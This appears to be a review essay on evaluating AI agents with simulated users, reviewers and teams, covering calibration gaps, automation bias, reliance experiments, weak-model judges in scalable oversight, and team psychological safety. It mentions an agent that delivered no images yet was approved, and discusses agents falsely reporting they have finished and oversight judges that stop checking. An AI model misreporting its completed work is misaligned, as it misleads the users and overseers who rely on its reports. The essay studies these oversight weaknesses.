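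So more than half of the 15.1 points could be an artefact, but the rest probably isn't. US participants succeeded at 30.8% of attempts in the 0% group, which is more than bad luck alone would explain in this example. In the 60% group they succeeded at only 39.0%, whereas we would expect about 57% if the simulator were perfect. Each group has only three tasks, so neither figure is precise. The usual way to avoid the artefact would be to sort the tasks using one set of simulated runs and calculate the simulated success rates from another.

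The averages over all 18 tasks avoid most of this problem, since bad luck at one end offsets good luck at the other. They suggest the simulation got the agent's overall success about right for speakers of Standard American English (50% against 50.6%) but overestimated it by more than 10 points for speakers of AAVE. A company that tested its agent only on these simulated customers would have no warning that the agent served some real customers much worse.

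Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to see who was at fault. With people, the user alone caused 28 of the failures and the agent alone caused 11. With simulated users, the user alone caused 18 and the agent alone caused 22. This is some of the most direct evidence that simulated users make too few of the errors that people make. However, part of the difference may come from participants misreading their instructions, an error real customers wouldn't make because they have no instructions to follow.

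### Changing only the simulator

A company with no human data could still test whether its result depends on which model plays the user. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench, covering telecoms support, an airline, a shop and a bank. Seven models each played the user on every task. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a difference of 15.2 points. Each model did each task only once, but the scores from seven identical simulators would typically differ by no more than about 6 points by chance. Seshadri and colleagues found a range of nearly 9 points among four user models when GPT-4o was the agent.

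A safety threshold could easily fall inside such a range. If a company requires 75% success before release, the same agent would pass with one simulated user and fail with another. Nothing in the simulation indicates which result is closer to the agent's success rate with real users.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulated user followed its instructions. They used a language model to write roughly six pass-or-fail criteria for each task, such as not revealing a phone number before the agent asks for it. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user meets every criterion. This is a strict measure, because a simulated user that meets each of six criteria 97% of the time, independently of the others, would score only 83% (0.97<sup>6</sup>). The seven models scored between 60% and 86%.

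In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken its instructions. The most common fault was giving information too early, as in one telecoms task where the user opened with its name and phone number. Such faults lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, whereas abandoning the goal lowered it by about 52. But among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user gave information too early. It had passed an easier test than the one the designers wrote, and the score didn't show this.

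The fidelity scores also contain errors. In telecoms, a program could check whether users had made the required changes to their phones. Of the 54 conversations in which they hadn't, the language model that did the grading marked 23 as meeting every criterion.

### Following a role and resembling a person

The User Fidelity Score rewards simulated users for following their instructions, but real people give details too early, forget some of what they wanted, and end the call before the problem is solved. A simulated user with a perfect score would do none of this. It would be useful for checking whether the agent can handle the task as written, but the results would underestimate how much goes wrong with real people.

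A simulated customer can follow its role description closely without seeming realistic. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted, with several very small models fine-tuned on about 88,000 support conversations from a telecoms company. A language-model judge gave GPT-4o-mini 4.82 for sticking to its role description, compared with 4.15 for the real customers and 4.12 for the best fine-tuned model. Sixteen volunteers who compared conversations without knowing their origin found GPT-4o-mini the least realistic, and could barely tell the best fine-tuned model's conversations from real ones. A trained classifier still told those two sets apart 97.7% of the time, so there were regular differences between them that the volunteers had missed.

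Making a simulated user sound human doesn't make it fail as people do. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested whether simulated users could reproduce the outcomes of 483 of the human τ-bench conversations. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with real people. Personas from a method called PPol made the customers sound much more natural, but the gap grew to 34 points. The paper's own method, which builds each persona from the real person's finished conversation, cut the gap to 12 points. Even then, the agent rarely failed in the same way as it had with that person, and agreement on the type of failure was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

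A prompt that describes real behaviour can backfire too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it also became twice as hesitant as people and showed less emotion than before, and its calibration gap rose from 18 to 29 points.

A simulated user can also break its role by accident in a way that looks human. In Jain and Sandhu's study, one model generated a message that it was switching off its phone's Airplane Mode, but never did so. The model wasn't imitating a human lapse, and nobody knows whether it makes this mistake as often as customers do. Annotators for *τ²-Bench* (2025), which lets simulated users operate a phone, found user errors in 40% of shop, 47% of airline and 16% of telecoms conversations. These rates measure the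 simulator's failures, so they can't serve as estimates of human error.

### What an over-helpful user hides

Suppose that when a customer leaves out the order number, an agent guesses it 20% of the time instead of asking, and sometimes cancels a stranger's order as a result. If real customers leave out the number in 30% of conversations, the agent guesses in 6% of all conversations. If simulated customers leave it out in only 3%, the agent guesses in 0.6%. A test with a hundred simulated customers would probably show the agent guessing once or not at all. The agent is equally dangerous in both cases, but the test rarely exposes this because simulated customers seldom leave out the number.

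Over-helpful simulated users can also repair the agent's mistakes. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as apps and games. One person wanted a program that draws a coloured sight over a video game, and complained that the colours were "just like not updating". The simulated version of this person found a mistake in the agent's code and told the agent which calls to fix. Users simulated with the same language model included code in their messages about three and a half times as often as real users. An agent that depends on such help will look more reliable in simulation than it is for a customer who can only report that the program doesn't work.

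A simulated user may also approve whatever it receives. In another session, the person had asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent drew both images, while the other left the folder empty and supplied only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A simulation like this can't support a claim that users will notice when an agent falsely reports that it has finished.

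Existing quality checks can miss this fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users, one at a time, and tested whether four published methods of evaluating simulators gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three methods detected five or six faults, and the one based on the User-Sim Index detected none. One fault was an instruction to approve broken work. In comparisons between groups of normal simulated users and groups given this instruction, the best measure from a method called VISTA ranked the normal group higher only 1% of the time. Screening simulators with that measure would therefore favor simulated users that approve broken work.

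The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they had also chosen the faults, and they counted a fault as detected if any one of its measures fell. The method's measures of group behaviour worked perfectly when every simulated user approved broken work, but did no better than guessing when only 10% to 50% of users did. A careless minority is more realistic than a group in which everyone is careless, and it is also more dangerous when one person makes repeated errors.

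Designers can instead add the errors themselves. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulates people cooking, tidying a flat and changing phone settings while an AI assistant watches and advises them. At scheduled points, a program takes over the simulated person and makes them skip a step or add the wrong ingredient, then gives back control once the person accepts the assistant's correction. This tests whether the assistant notices errors that a cooperative simulated user would rarely make. But because the designers decide how often the errors happen, a claim about how many accidents the assistant will prevent in real kitchens also needs data on what goes wrong there.

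### Do more capable models simulate better?

More capable models are mostly not better at simulating users if they only have a prompt. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, newer GPT models generally scored higher on the User-Sim Index, but other model families did not reliably improve. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Developers train these models to be better assistants, which means being clearer, more patient and better organised than many customers are.

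A more capable model does seem to make a better simulated user once it has been trained on human conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants by letting each practise with a different simulated user, and then had 283 people try them. People preferred the assistant that had practised with a role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one that had practised with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages 58% of the time. In automated tests, a larger simulator produced a better assistant only if the simulator was fine-tuned. The study didn't measure whether the simulated users made human errors.

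A small trained model can match the agent's success rate more closely than a far more capable model can. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a calibration gap of 6.9 points on τ-bench's customer-service tasks for a simulator with 9 billion parameters, versus 18.8 for GPT-5.5. But when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the same small simulator on their sessions with apps and games, it ranked last of six. It was at a disadvantage because it received only the agent's messages and not the files the agent had made. Even so, its success on customer-service tasks did not predict how well it would simulate people inspecting an agent's work.

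## Trusting and checking AI advice

The simulated user that called a folder with no images "perfect" had accepted an AI system's work without properly checking it. Real people do this too, and it is the central error in human oversight, because a reviewer who accepts whatever the AI produces adds no protection.

### Automation bias in people

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the automated aid didn't flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A doctor who adopts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis makes an error of commission, while a programmer who overlooks a security hole because the scanner reported nothing makes an error of omission. Experimenters can measure errors of commission by planting bad advice, and errors of omission by planting a hazard that the aid doesn't flag.

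*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20).

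That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from being misled.

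Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what makes people more likely to accept bad suggestions. They asked 2,784 Americans to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they flagged accepted more wrong ones. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

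Simulated people may get both of these effects wrong. Typing a correction takes a language model no effort, so effort does not directly deter it from making one. Peng and colleagues' digital twins also gave more favourable views of technology than the people they were modelled on, so a workforce of such twins would contain too few of the sceptics who catch errors.

There is also no single human rate of automation bias for a simulation to match. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

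Seeing an AI make errors affects how much people trust it, though perhaps less than it should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

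The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept failing at the same rates, using it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. The bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants undervalued the reliable tool and barely distinguished it from the unreliable one. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about those instructions may explain part of the low bids.

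Anthis and colleagues predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones, as earlier research suggested. The difference was about a cent and not statistically significant. This result would make a good test for simulated people, because a model trained on the earlier research may well repeat the prediction. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not how carefully people check its output.

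### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Telling people to check an AI's answer may not be enough, because people tend to favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and gave a final estimate.

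Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. If an answer rests on five true statements and one false one, a person who looks them up will mostly find support. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't prevent this. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, but it didn't improve their accuracy.

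In the end, the freelancers answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. Ten other people who did the research without any AI also got 73%. The questions evidently misled some people who had no AI, so confirmation bias may not explain all of the misplaced confidence.

Scores varied much more among the ten people without AI, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for those who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people with AI. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if most people followed the AI most of the time. Anyone who always followed it would score exactly 75% and get the same 12 questions wrong. Real people with AI answer similarly in this situation, so a simulation with more varied reviewers would underestimate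 how often they all miss the same error.

### A reliance experiment with 50 people

In October 2026, two researchers tried to use simulated users to replicate a human experiment on reliance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiment, reported in *Rel-A.I.*, in which 50 people played a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question and the beginning of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could either use the agent's answer or look up the answer later. Using a correct answer earned points, using a wrong one lost points, and choosing to look it up scored nothing. The points didn't affect the players' pay.

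Five agents each specialised in one subject and answered 18 questions. Each agent began four answers confidently, ten with moderate confidence ("I think it's...") and four with uncertainty ("I'm not sure it's..."). For each of the 15 combinations of subject and wording, the researchers published the share of choices in which people relied on the agent.

The game covers only the first part of automation bias. People can't check the agent's answer because they don't see it, so the game measures how much they trust an agent because of its subject and wording. Relying on the agent isn't necessarily an error, since the agent may be right.

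Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models the same 90 questions. The table shows how often, in percent, people and Mistral Small relied on the agent. Mistral Small was one of the models that came closest to the human figures.

| Subject | People: confident wording | People: moderate | People: uncertain | Mistral Small: confident wording | Mistral Small: moderate | Mistral Small: uncertain |
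|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1 | 58.5 | 14.6 | 43.2 | 35.0 | 13.5 |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0 | 59.8 | 12.0 | 36.4 | 27.8 | 11.0 |
| Philosophy | 89.1 | 52.7 | 6.2 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 14.5 |
| World religion | 83.9 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 49.1 | 34.4 | 9.1 |
| Law | 83.3 | 49.6 | 7.3 | 33.4 | 23.7 | 7.3 |

The agent's wording affected people's reliance on it much more than its subject did. On average, people relied on 87% of confident answers and 9% of uncertain ones. With the same wording, reliance differed by no more than about 10 points between subjects, and was generally higher for mathematics and algebra. Mistral Small also relied more on confident answers, but the difference was only 32 points, compared with 77 for people. It relied most on the philosophy agent, whatever the wording.

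### How far off the simulated users were

Wang and Hu ran two versions of the test. In the first, four small models replied that they would rely on the agent or look up the answer. The smallest, Qwen 0.5B, always looked it up. When the agent's wording was confident or moderate, two others relied on it much less often than people did. The fourth, Phi 3.5 mini, relied on the agent in 66% to 93% of cases even when its wording was uncertain, depending on the subject, compared with 6% to 15% for people.

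The second version used four models, most of them larger. Wang and Hu read off the probability that each model gave to the option "rely" instead of collecting replies. They labelled that option A in one run and B in another, then averaged the two because models can prefer a letter or position regardless of the option's meaning. Swapping the options changed the rates by 4 to 8 points on average and by almost 25 points in the worst case, which is more than any difference between subjects in the human results.

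To score the models, let R be a model's reliance rate for one combination of subject and wording, and H the human rate. The level error is the average of |R − H| over the 15 combinations. The difference error compares two subjects, a and b, with the same wording. It is the average over all 30 such pairs of

|(R<sub>a</sub> − R<sub>b</sub>) − (H<sub>a</sub> − H<sub>b</sub>)|.

For example, people relied on a confident mathematics agent 6.8 points more often than on a confident law agent. The difference was 9.8 points when Mistral Small simulated people, an error of 3 points, and 53.4 points when Qwen 72B did, an error of 46.6 points. The next table gives the averages in percentage points and the rank correlation between simulated and human rates.

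| Source of the 15 rates | Level error | Difference error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 0.5B, which never relied on the agent | 50.1 | 4.6 | undefined |
| Human average for each wording, ignoring subject | 3.2 | 4.6 | 0.94 |
| Repeat of the human study (estimate) | 2.5 | 3.5 | not given |

Mistral Small had the lowest errors in the second version of the test, but assuming that the subject makes no difference would have given a better estimate of the differences between subjects. The smallest model matched this assumption by accident, because its simulated user never relied on the agent and so showed no differences. A low error in estimating differences is therefore poor evidence for a simulation when the human differences are small.

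Qwen 72B's correlation of 0.87 mostly reflects that people and models both trust confident wording more. A rule that uses only the wording gets 0.94. Qwen 72B's level error was also worse than the 27.2 points from guessing the overall human average for every combination. A designer could still have learned from these models that confident wording increases reliance, but the models would have been misleading about the size of the increase and about which subjects need a warning.

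Giving the simulated users different characters didn't solve the problem. Wang and Hu wrote eight user descriptions that varied in familiarity with trivia, use of chatbots and habits of checking answers. The descriptions reduced Phi 3.5 mini's level error from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased its difference error from 10.3 to 17.2. A researcher looking only at the levels would have thought the simulation much improved.

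### The agent's specialty and the question

In the original game, the law agent answered only law questions, so if people trust it less than the mathematics agent, the cause could be its stated specialty or the questions themselves. Wang and Hu therefore used a crossed design, giving three models every question paired with every specialty. With 90 questions, five specialties, three wordings and two orders of the options, this took 2,700 prompts per model.

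Mistral Small relied on a confident agent 13.3 points more often when the agent's specialty matched the question, and Qwen 72B did so 23.7 points more often. Averaged over all the questions, Mistral Small trusted a confident mathematics agent only 0.4 points less than a confident law agent, because each specialty gains on its own 18 questions and these gains largely cancel out.

The human data can't show whether people do the same, because no participant saw a law agent answer a mathematics question. The simulation has at least produced a specific hypothesis, which researchers could test on people in an experiment with far fewer conditions.

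### Limits of the replication

Wang and Hu tested only open models from 2024, with at most 72 billion parameters. A current model might do better, although in other tests, more capable prompted models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

The human data are also sparse, with only 15 averages from 50 people and no individual choices. Wang and Hu estimate that only eight of the 30 differences between subjects are clearly larger than chance would produce, and all eight compare mathematics or algebra with another subject. The original researchers hadn't published which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. The 3.5 points expected from a repeat study is also an estimate. It treats all choices as independent, although each person made many, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

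Newer models wouldn't remove another limit. Each simulated choice was made in a new conversation, while each person played many rounds and got to know the agents. In a separate experiment, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied on moderately confident answers about 5 points less when the agent usually sounded more confident. A simulated user that has seen none of the agent's earlier answers can't react this way or grow careless after a long run of correct answers.

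### Weaker models as human judges

Researchers in scalable oversight study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In many experiments, a weaker language model takes the person's place. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and grid puzzles and argue for its solutions. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. In a second condition, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution and why.

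Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped the judge avoid endorsing wrong solutions only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising them and the judge verified what the critic said. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with the critic. In the other two, the critic didn't help, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion to summarise.

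This resembles automation bias, and a tired human judge might do the same. But the experiment had no human judges, so it can't show how often people would stop checking or whether they would do so with the same critics.

A weaker model shares one important limitation with a less expert person. Neither can check an answer by solving the problem itself, so both depend on the arguments and evidence they receive. It is therefore reasonable to use a weaker model to test whether an oversight method can make up for a lack of ability.

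The judge's own knowledge also matters. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people alone. They concluded that people probably succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This works only if the person knows things that the model doesn't. A weaker model standing in for the person is likely to know fewer such things, especially if the same company trained both models, as in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings. An experiment with a model as the judge could therefore underestimate what a person would contribute.

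A weaker model also lacks several causes of human error that are unrelated to ability. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, through fatigue or habituation (paying less attention to a repeated signal). A model that receives each case in a new conversation judges the fiftieth as it would have judged the first. It also isn't short of time and can't lose its job over a bad approval, even if the prompt mentions a deadline or a disciplinary hearing.

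Some model judges reject correct AI advice, the opposite error from that of people who trust AI too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. But as those claims became more detailed, the strictest model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models barely changed.

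These catch rates come from easy conditions. The prompt warned the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and a customer review revealing the error was always in front of them. People might also do well under such conditions. Nevertheless, the result shows why a researcher needs to measure both kinds of error. Signal detection theory does this by separating a judge's ability to tell bad work from good, d′, from its readiness to reject, c. If the judge rejects a share H of the bad work and a share F of the good work, then

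d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. Suppose a person rejects 60% of bad work and 5% of good work, while a model rejects 99% of bad work and 67% of good work. Both have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are equally able to tell the two apart. But c is 0.7 for the person and −1.4 for the model. If the model stood in for the person, the simulation would make errors look very rare and exaggerate the amount of good work sent back.

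In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before answering, and some first read its arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues compare this result with an earlier study by Kenton and colleagues, which used weak models as judges. The model judges showed the same benefit, but they also became less accurate when the stronger model was right, which the people did not. The two studies used different questions and procedures, so the difference may not come from using people instead of models as judges. If it does, a researcher who tested the method only on model judges would have found a disadvantage that doesn't apply to people.

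## Experiments with human and simulated teams

In the experiments on trusting AI advice, each person judged the AI's work alone. Control rooms, hospitals and government offices rely on teams, partly because one member can object when another is about to make a mistake. A simulated team therefore has to reproduce how members respond to one another as well as what each would decide alone. To test whether simulations do this, researchers have put human and simulated teams through the same scenarios.

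### A crisis with an AI-enabled weapon

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The experts played senior US officials advising the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were harassing an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The ships had a new AI-enabled defence system that could choose targets and fire by itself. In the first move, each team recommended when the ships could fire and how much to leave to the system. The scenario then had the system fire on militia boats and kill people, whatever the team had advised, and in the second move the team planned a response. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, and a team could choose several.

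The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate 80 games each. GPT-3.5's simulated teams matched the human teams on 16 of the 21 actions, meaning that the difference in how often they chose each action was not statistically significant. GPT-4's teams matched on 10 actions and GPT-4o's on 9. This is a loose standard, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if half of the human teams chose an action, the simulated teams' rate would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to count as a mismatch.

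GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on the most actions but was the worst at predicting what would change their decisions. The researchers varied the AI system's accuracy, the crew's training and how aggressively China behaved. Only China's behaviour had a detectable effect on the human teams. The same was true of the teams simulated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5's teams also responded to the crew's training. The model that best estimates how often teams would let the weapon fire by itself may therefore not be the best for deciding whether training matters.

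In each game, one model wrote the whole conversation between six players. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the model that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. The one exception was a brief debate about the weapon's accuracy. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices. A simulation like this can't show whether a more cautious team would have decided not to fire.

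Longer dialogues led to more actions and more aggressive ones. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level of aggression, but moved all three models away from the human number of actions. Researchers choose the dialogue length, as they do the sampling temperature, and either choice can change the result.

These were 2024 models, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable ones to hold better discussions. One model wrote every part, which may also have caused some of the harmony, since no player had a separate memory or private opinion.

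### Separate agents for each member

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a separate agent for each team member, though all ran on GPT-4o. It simulated 771 groups from a 2022 study by Kertzer and colleagues. In 406 groups the members were equals, and in the other 365 a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The agents had personas based on survey answers, read a shared chat, chose in each round whether to speak, and gave their final answers privately.

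The groups faced three foreign-policy problems, each designed to reveal a known bias. In one, they chose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In another, they judged whether a rival country had caused an incident deliberately. In the third, they rated a proposal from either their own side or a rival.

There were six effects to compare, one for each combination of three problems and two kinds of group. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of them, but guessing each direction at random would match at least five 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have learned about them in training. The simulated and human effects differed significantly in size in three of the six comparisons.

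The transcripts suggest why one effect was missing from the simulations. People tended to see deaths in the incident as a sign that the rival had acted deliberately. The simulated groups gave more weight to the phrase "without further information" in the question than to the deaths, and called for more intelligence before judging.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much members still disagreed after the discussion, using the variance of their final answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The epidemic problem had only two options, so a group of four with one dissenter has a variance of 0.25.

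| Problem | Kind of group | Human groups | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Equals | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Epidemic | Leader and advisers | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Cause of the incident | Equals | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Cause of the incident | Leader and advisers | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Rival's proposal | Equals | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Rival's proposal | Leader and advisers | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The simulated groups disagreed too much about the epidemic and too little about the other two problems. These results cover only 879 of 1,619 eligible cases, because at least one agent gave no usable answer in the rest. In groups of equals, people who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's decision instead of their own, which hides some human disagreement.

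In the epidemic transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, agents took positions that suited their personas and rarely changed them, so the extra disagreement didn't come from livelier debate. This rigidity could be as misleading as the harmony in the wargame. A simulated crew member may object to a dangerous plan and persuade no one only because the agents rarely change their minds.

Other agents abandon correct answers too easily. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 human group chats with discussions between three agents. The groups worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each member answered alone before the discussion. Of the people who started with the right answer, 19.6% ended with a wrong one. In groups of three identical models, the figure ranged from 12.2% for gpt-oss-20b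 to 78.7% for Qwen3-4B. Even when all three agents started with the right answer, at least one ended with a wrong one in about 35% of runs.

On average, the agents followed the majority more than people did and settled on an answer earlier. They were also less likely to bring up a card that only one member had picked. However, a lone member with the right answer persuaded the others more often in the simulations. When all three members began with different answers and one was right, at least one member still had a wrong answer at the end in 79% of the human groups but only 51% of the simulated ones. There were just 56 such human groups, and all the models were small. Still, a simulation whose agents conform too much overall could overestimate how often one observant person persuades everyone else.

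### What missing dissent hides

Safety claims about teams often assume that people who notice a danger will speak up, and that their concern will reach someone with authority to act. They may also assume that the team will resist groupthink, in which people suppress doubts because they want to agree. A simulation can't test these assumptions unless the team members in it sometimes disagree, and for reasons like those of real people.

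Suppose three junior members of a crew each have a 40% chance of noticing that a valve is in the wrong position, and each one who notices has a 50% chance of telling the leader. If they act independently, the leader hears about the valve 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. If simulated juniors each have only a 20% chance of noticing but always report what they notice, the leader also hears about it 49% of the time.

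The simulation matches the real team's reporting rate but would mislead a manager about how to improve it. If the real juniors always spoke up, the leader would hear about the valve 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. Encouraging the simulated juniors to speak up would change nothing, because they already do.

To tell whether a team member withheld something or didn't know it, researchers need to record what members think privately as well as what they tell the group. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) does this for teams of AI agents, estimating from their conversations how often they withhold a dissenting answer. Discussion helps less as this rate approaches a critical threshold, and doesn't help at all above it. The rate depends partly on the agents' instructions, so a researcher who writes "speak freely" or "respect the chain of command" in a prompt may decide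 the result in advance. Researchers need data from real crews to know which instruction is realistic.

People also keep quiet because they fear a superior or don't want to look foolish, and assigning ranks to agents doesn't necessarily reproduce this. When Tak and colleagues cast some agents as teachers and others as students, the discussions became more rigid, but some teachers who had started with the right answer gave it up. A simulation in which senior members defer to junior ones would make challenging a boss look easier than it is.

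Complex emergencies may be harder still to simulate. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) found that coordination and the emergence of leaders were noticeably weaker in simulated teams than in human ones, and that the agents exchanged fewer messages as the scenario became more complex. If a simulated crew raises no alarm in a complicated accident, the cause may be this drop in communication rather than the plant or its procedures.

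### Leaders, blame and speaking up

The preprint *Simulating Team Psychological Safety with Large Language Models* (2026) directly addresses speaking up. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without suffering for it. Deliberately making real workplaces feel unsafe would be unethical, so a valid simulation would be especially useful.

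The preprint reports an experiment with 247 human teams and 5,280 teams simulated using five models. Each had five members and a leader who followed a script. Some leaders invited objections and admitted that they didn't have all the answers, while others announced a decision and brushed objections aside. The teams also read that their organisation either treated errors as a chance to improve (a learning culture) or counted them against people in performance reviews (a blaming culture). After discussing a work problem for 30 minutes (simulated minutes, for the agents), the members rated their team's psychological safety on a seven-point scale.

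The preprint reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An inviting leader raised psychological safety by 2.21 in simulated teams and 1.58 in human teams. A learning culture raised it by 1.39 in simulated teams and 0.97 in human teams. The simulated effects were about 1.4 times as large as the human ones, so the preprint recommends multiplying such simulated effects by about 0.70 to predict human results.

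It also reports a correlation of 0.97 between the simulated and human patterns for these main effects. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the pattern consists of only four combinations of leader and culture. A crude rule that gives a team one point for an inviting leader and one for a learning culture would also correlate at about 0.97 with the effects reported for people. The correlation was only 0.43 for how the effects varied with the mix of genders, generations, cultures and professions in a team. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since 247 teams are too few to measure such small differences well.

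The simulated members interacted, each with its own prompt and access to the whole discussion. But the main results come from questionnaires the agents completed afterwards. A model also counted questions, challenges and admissions of error in the transcripts. These counts are closer to what a safety claim needs, but the preprint presents them as supplementary. The scenarios also don't give any particular member a mistake to admit. The experiment therefore measures whether members rate their team as safe, not whether anyone would report an error they could have hidden.

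The prompts contained much of the expected answer. The template for the agents' instructions had slots for the leadership style and the culture. The briefing for the learning culture included the statement "Psychological safety is strategic" and an explanation that teams make better decisions when they feel safe admitting mistakes. The survey included a reminder that the organisation expected and valued open discussion of mistakes. An agent could give the expected ratings from this text alone. The researchers could have tested whether the discussion affected the ratings by giving some agents the briefing and the survey without a discussion.

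The preprint also describes eight control tests in which psychological safety shouldn't have changed. In two of them, the simulated teams showed a significant effect, once from the team's name and once from being told to expect an evaluation. The preprint offers new explanations for both and counts all eight tests as successes. The human teams reacted to the evaluation much as the simulated ones did, which supports the simulation but still contradicts the original prediction.

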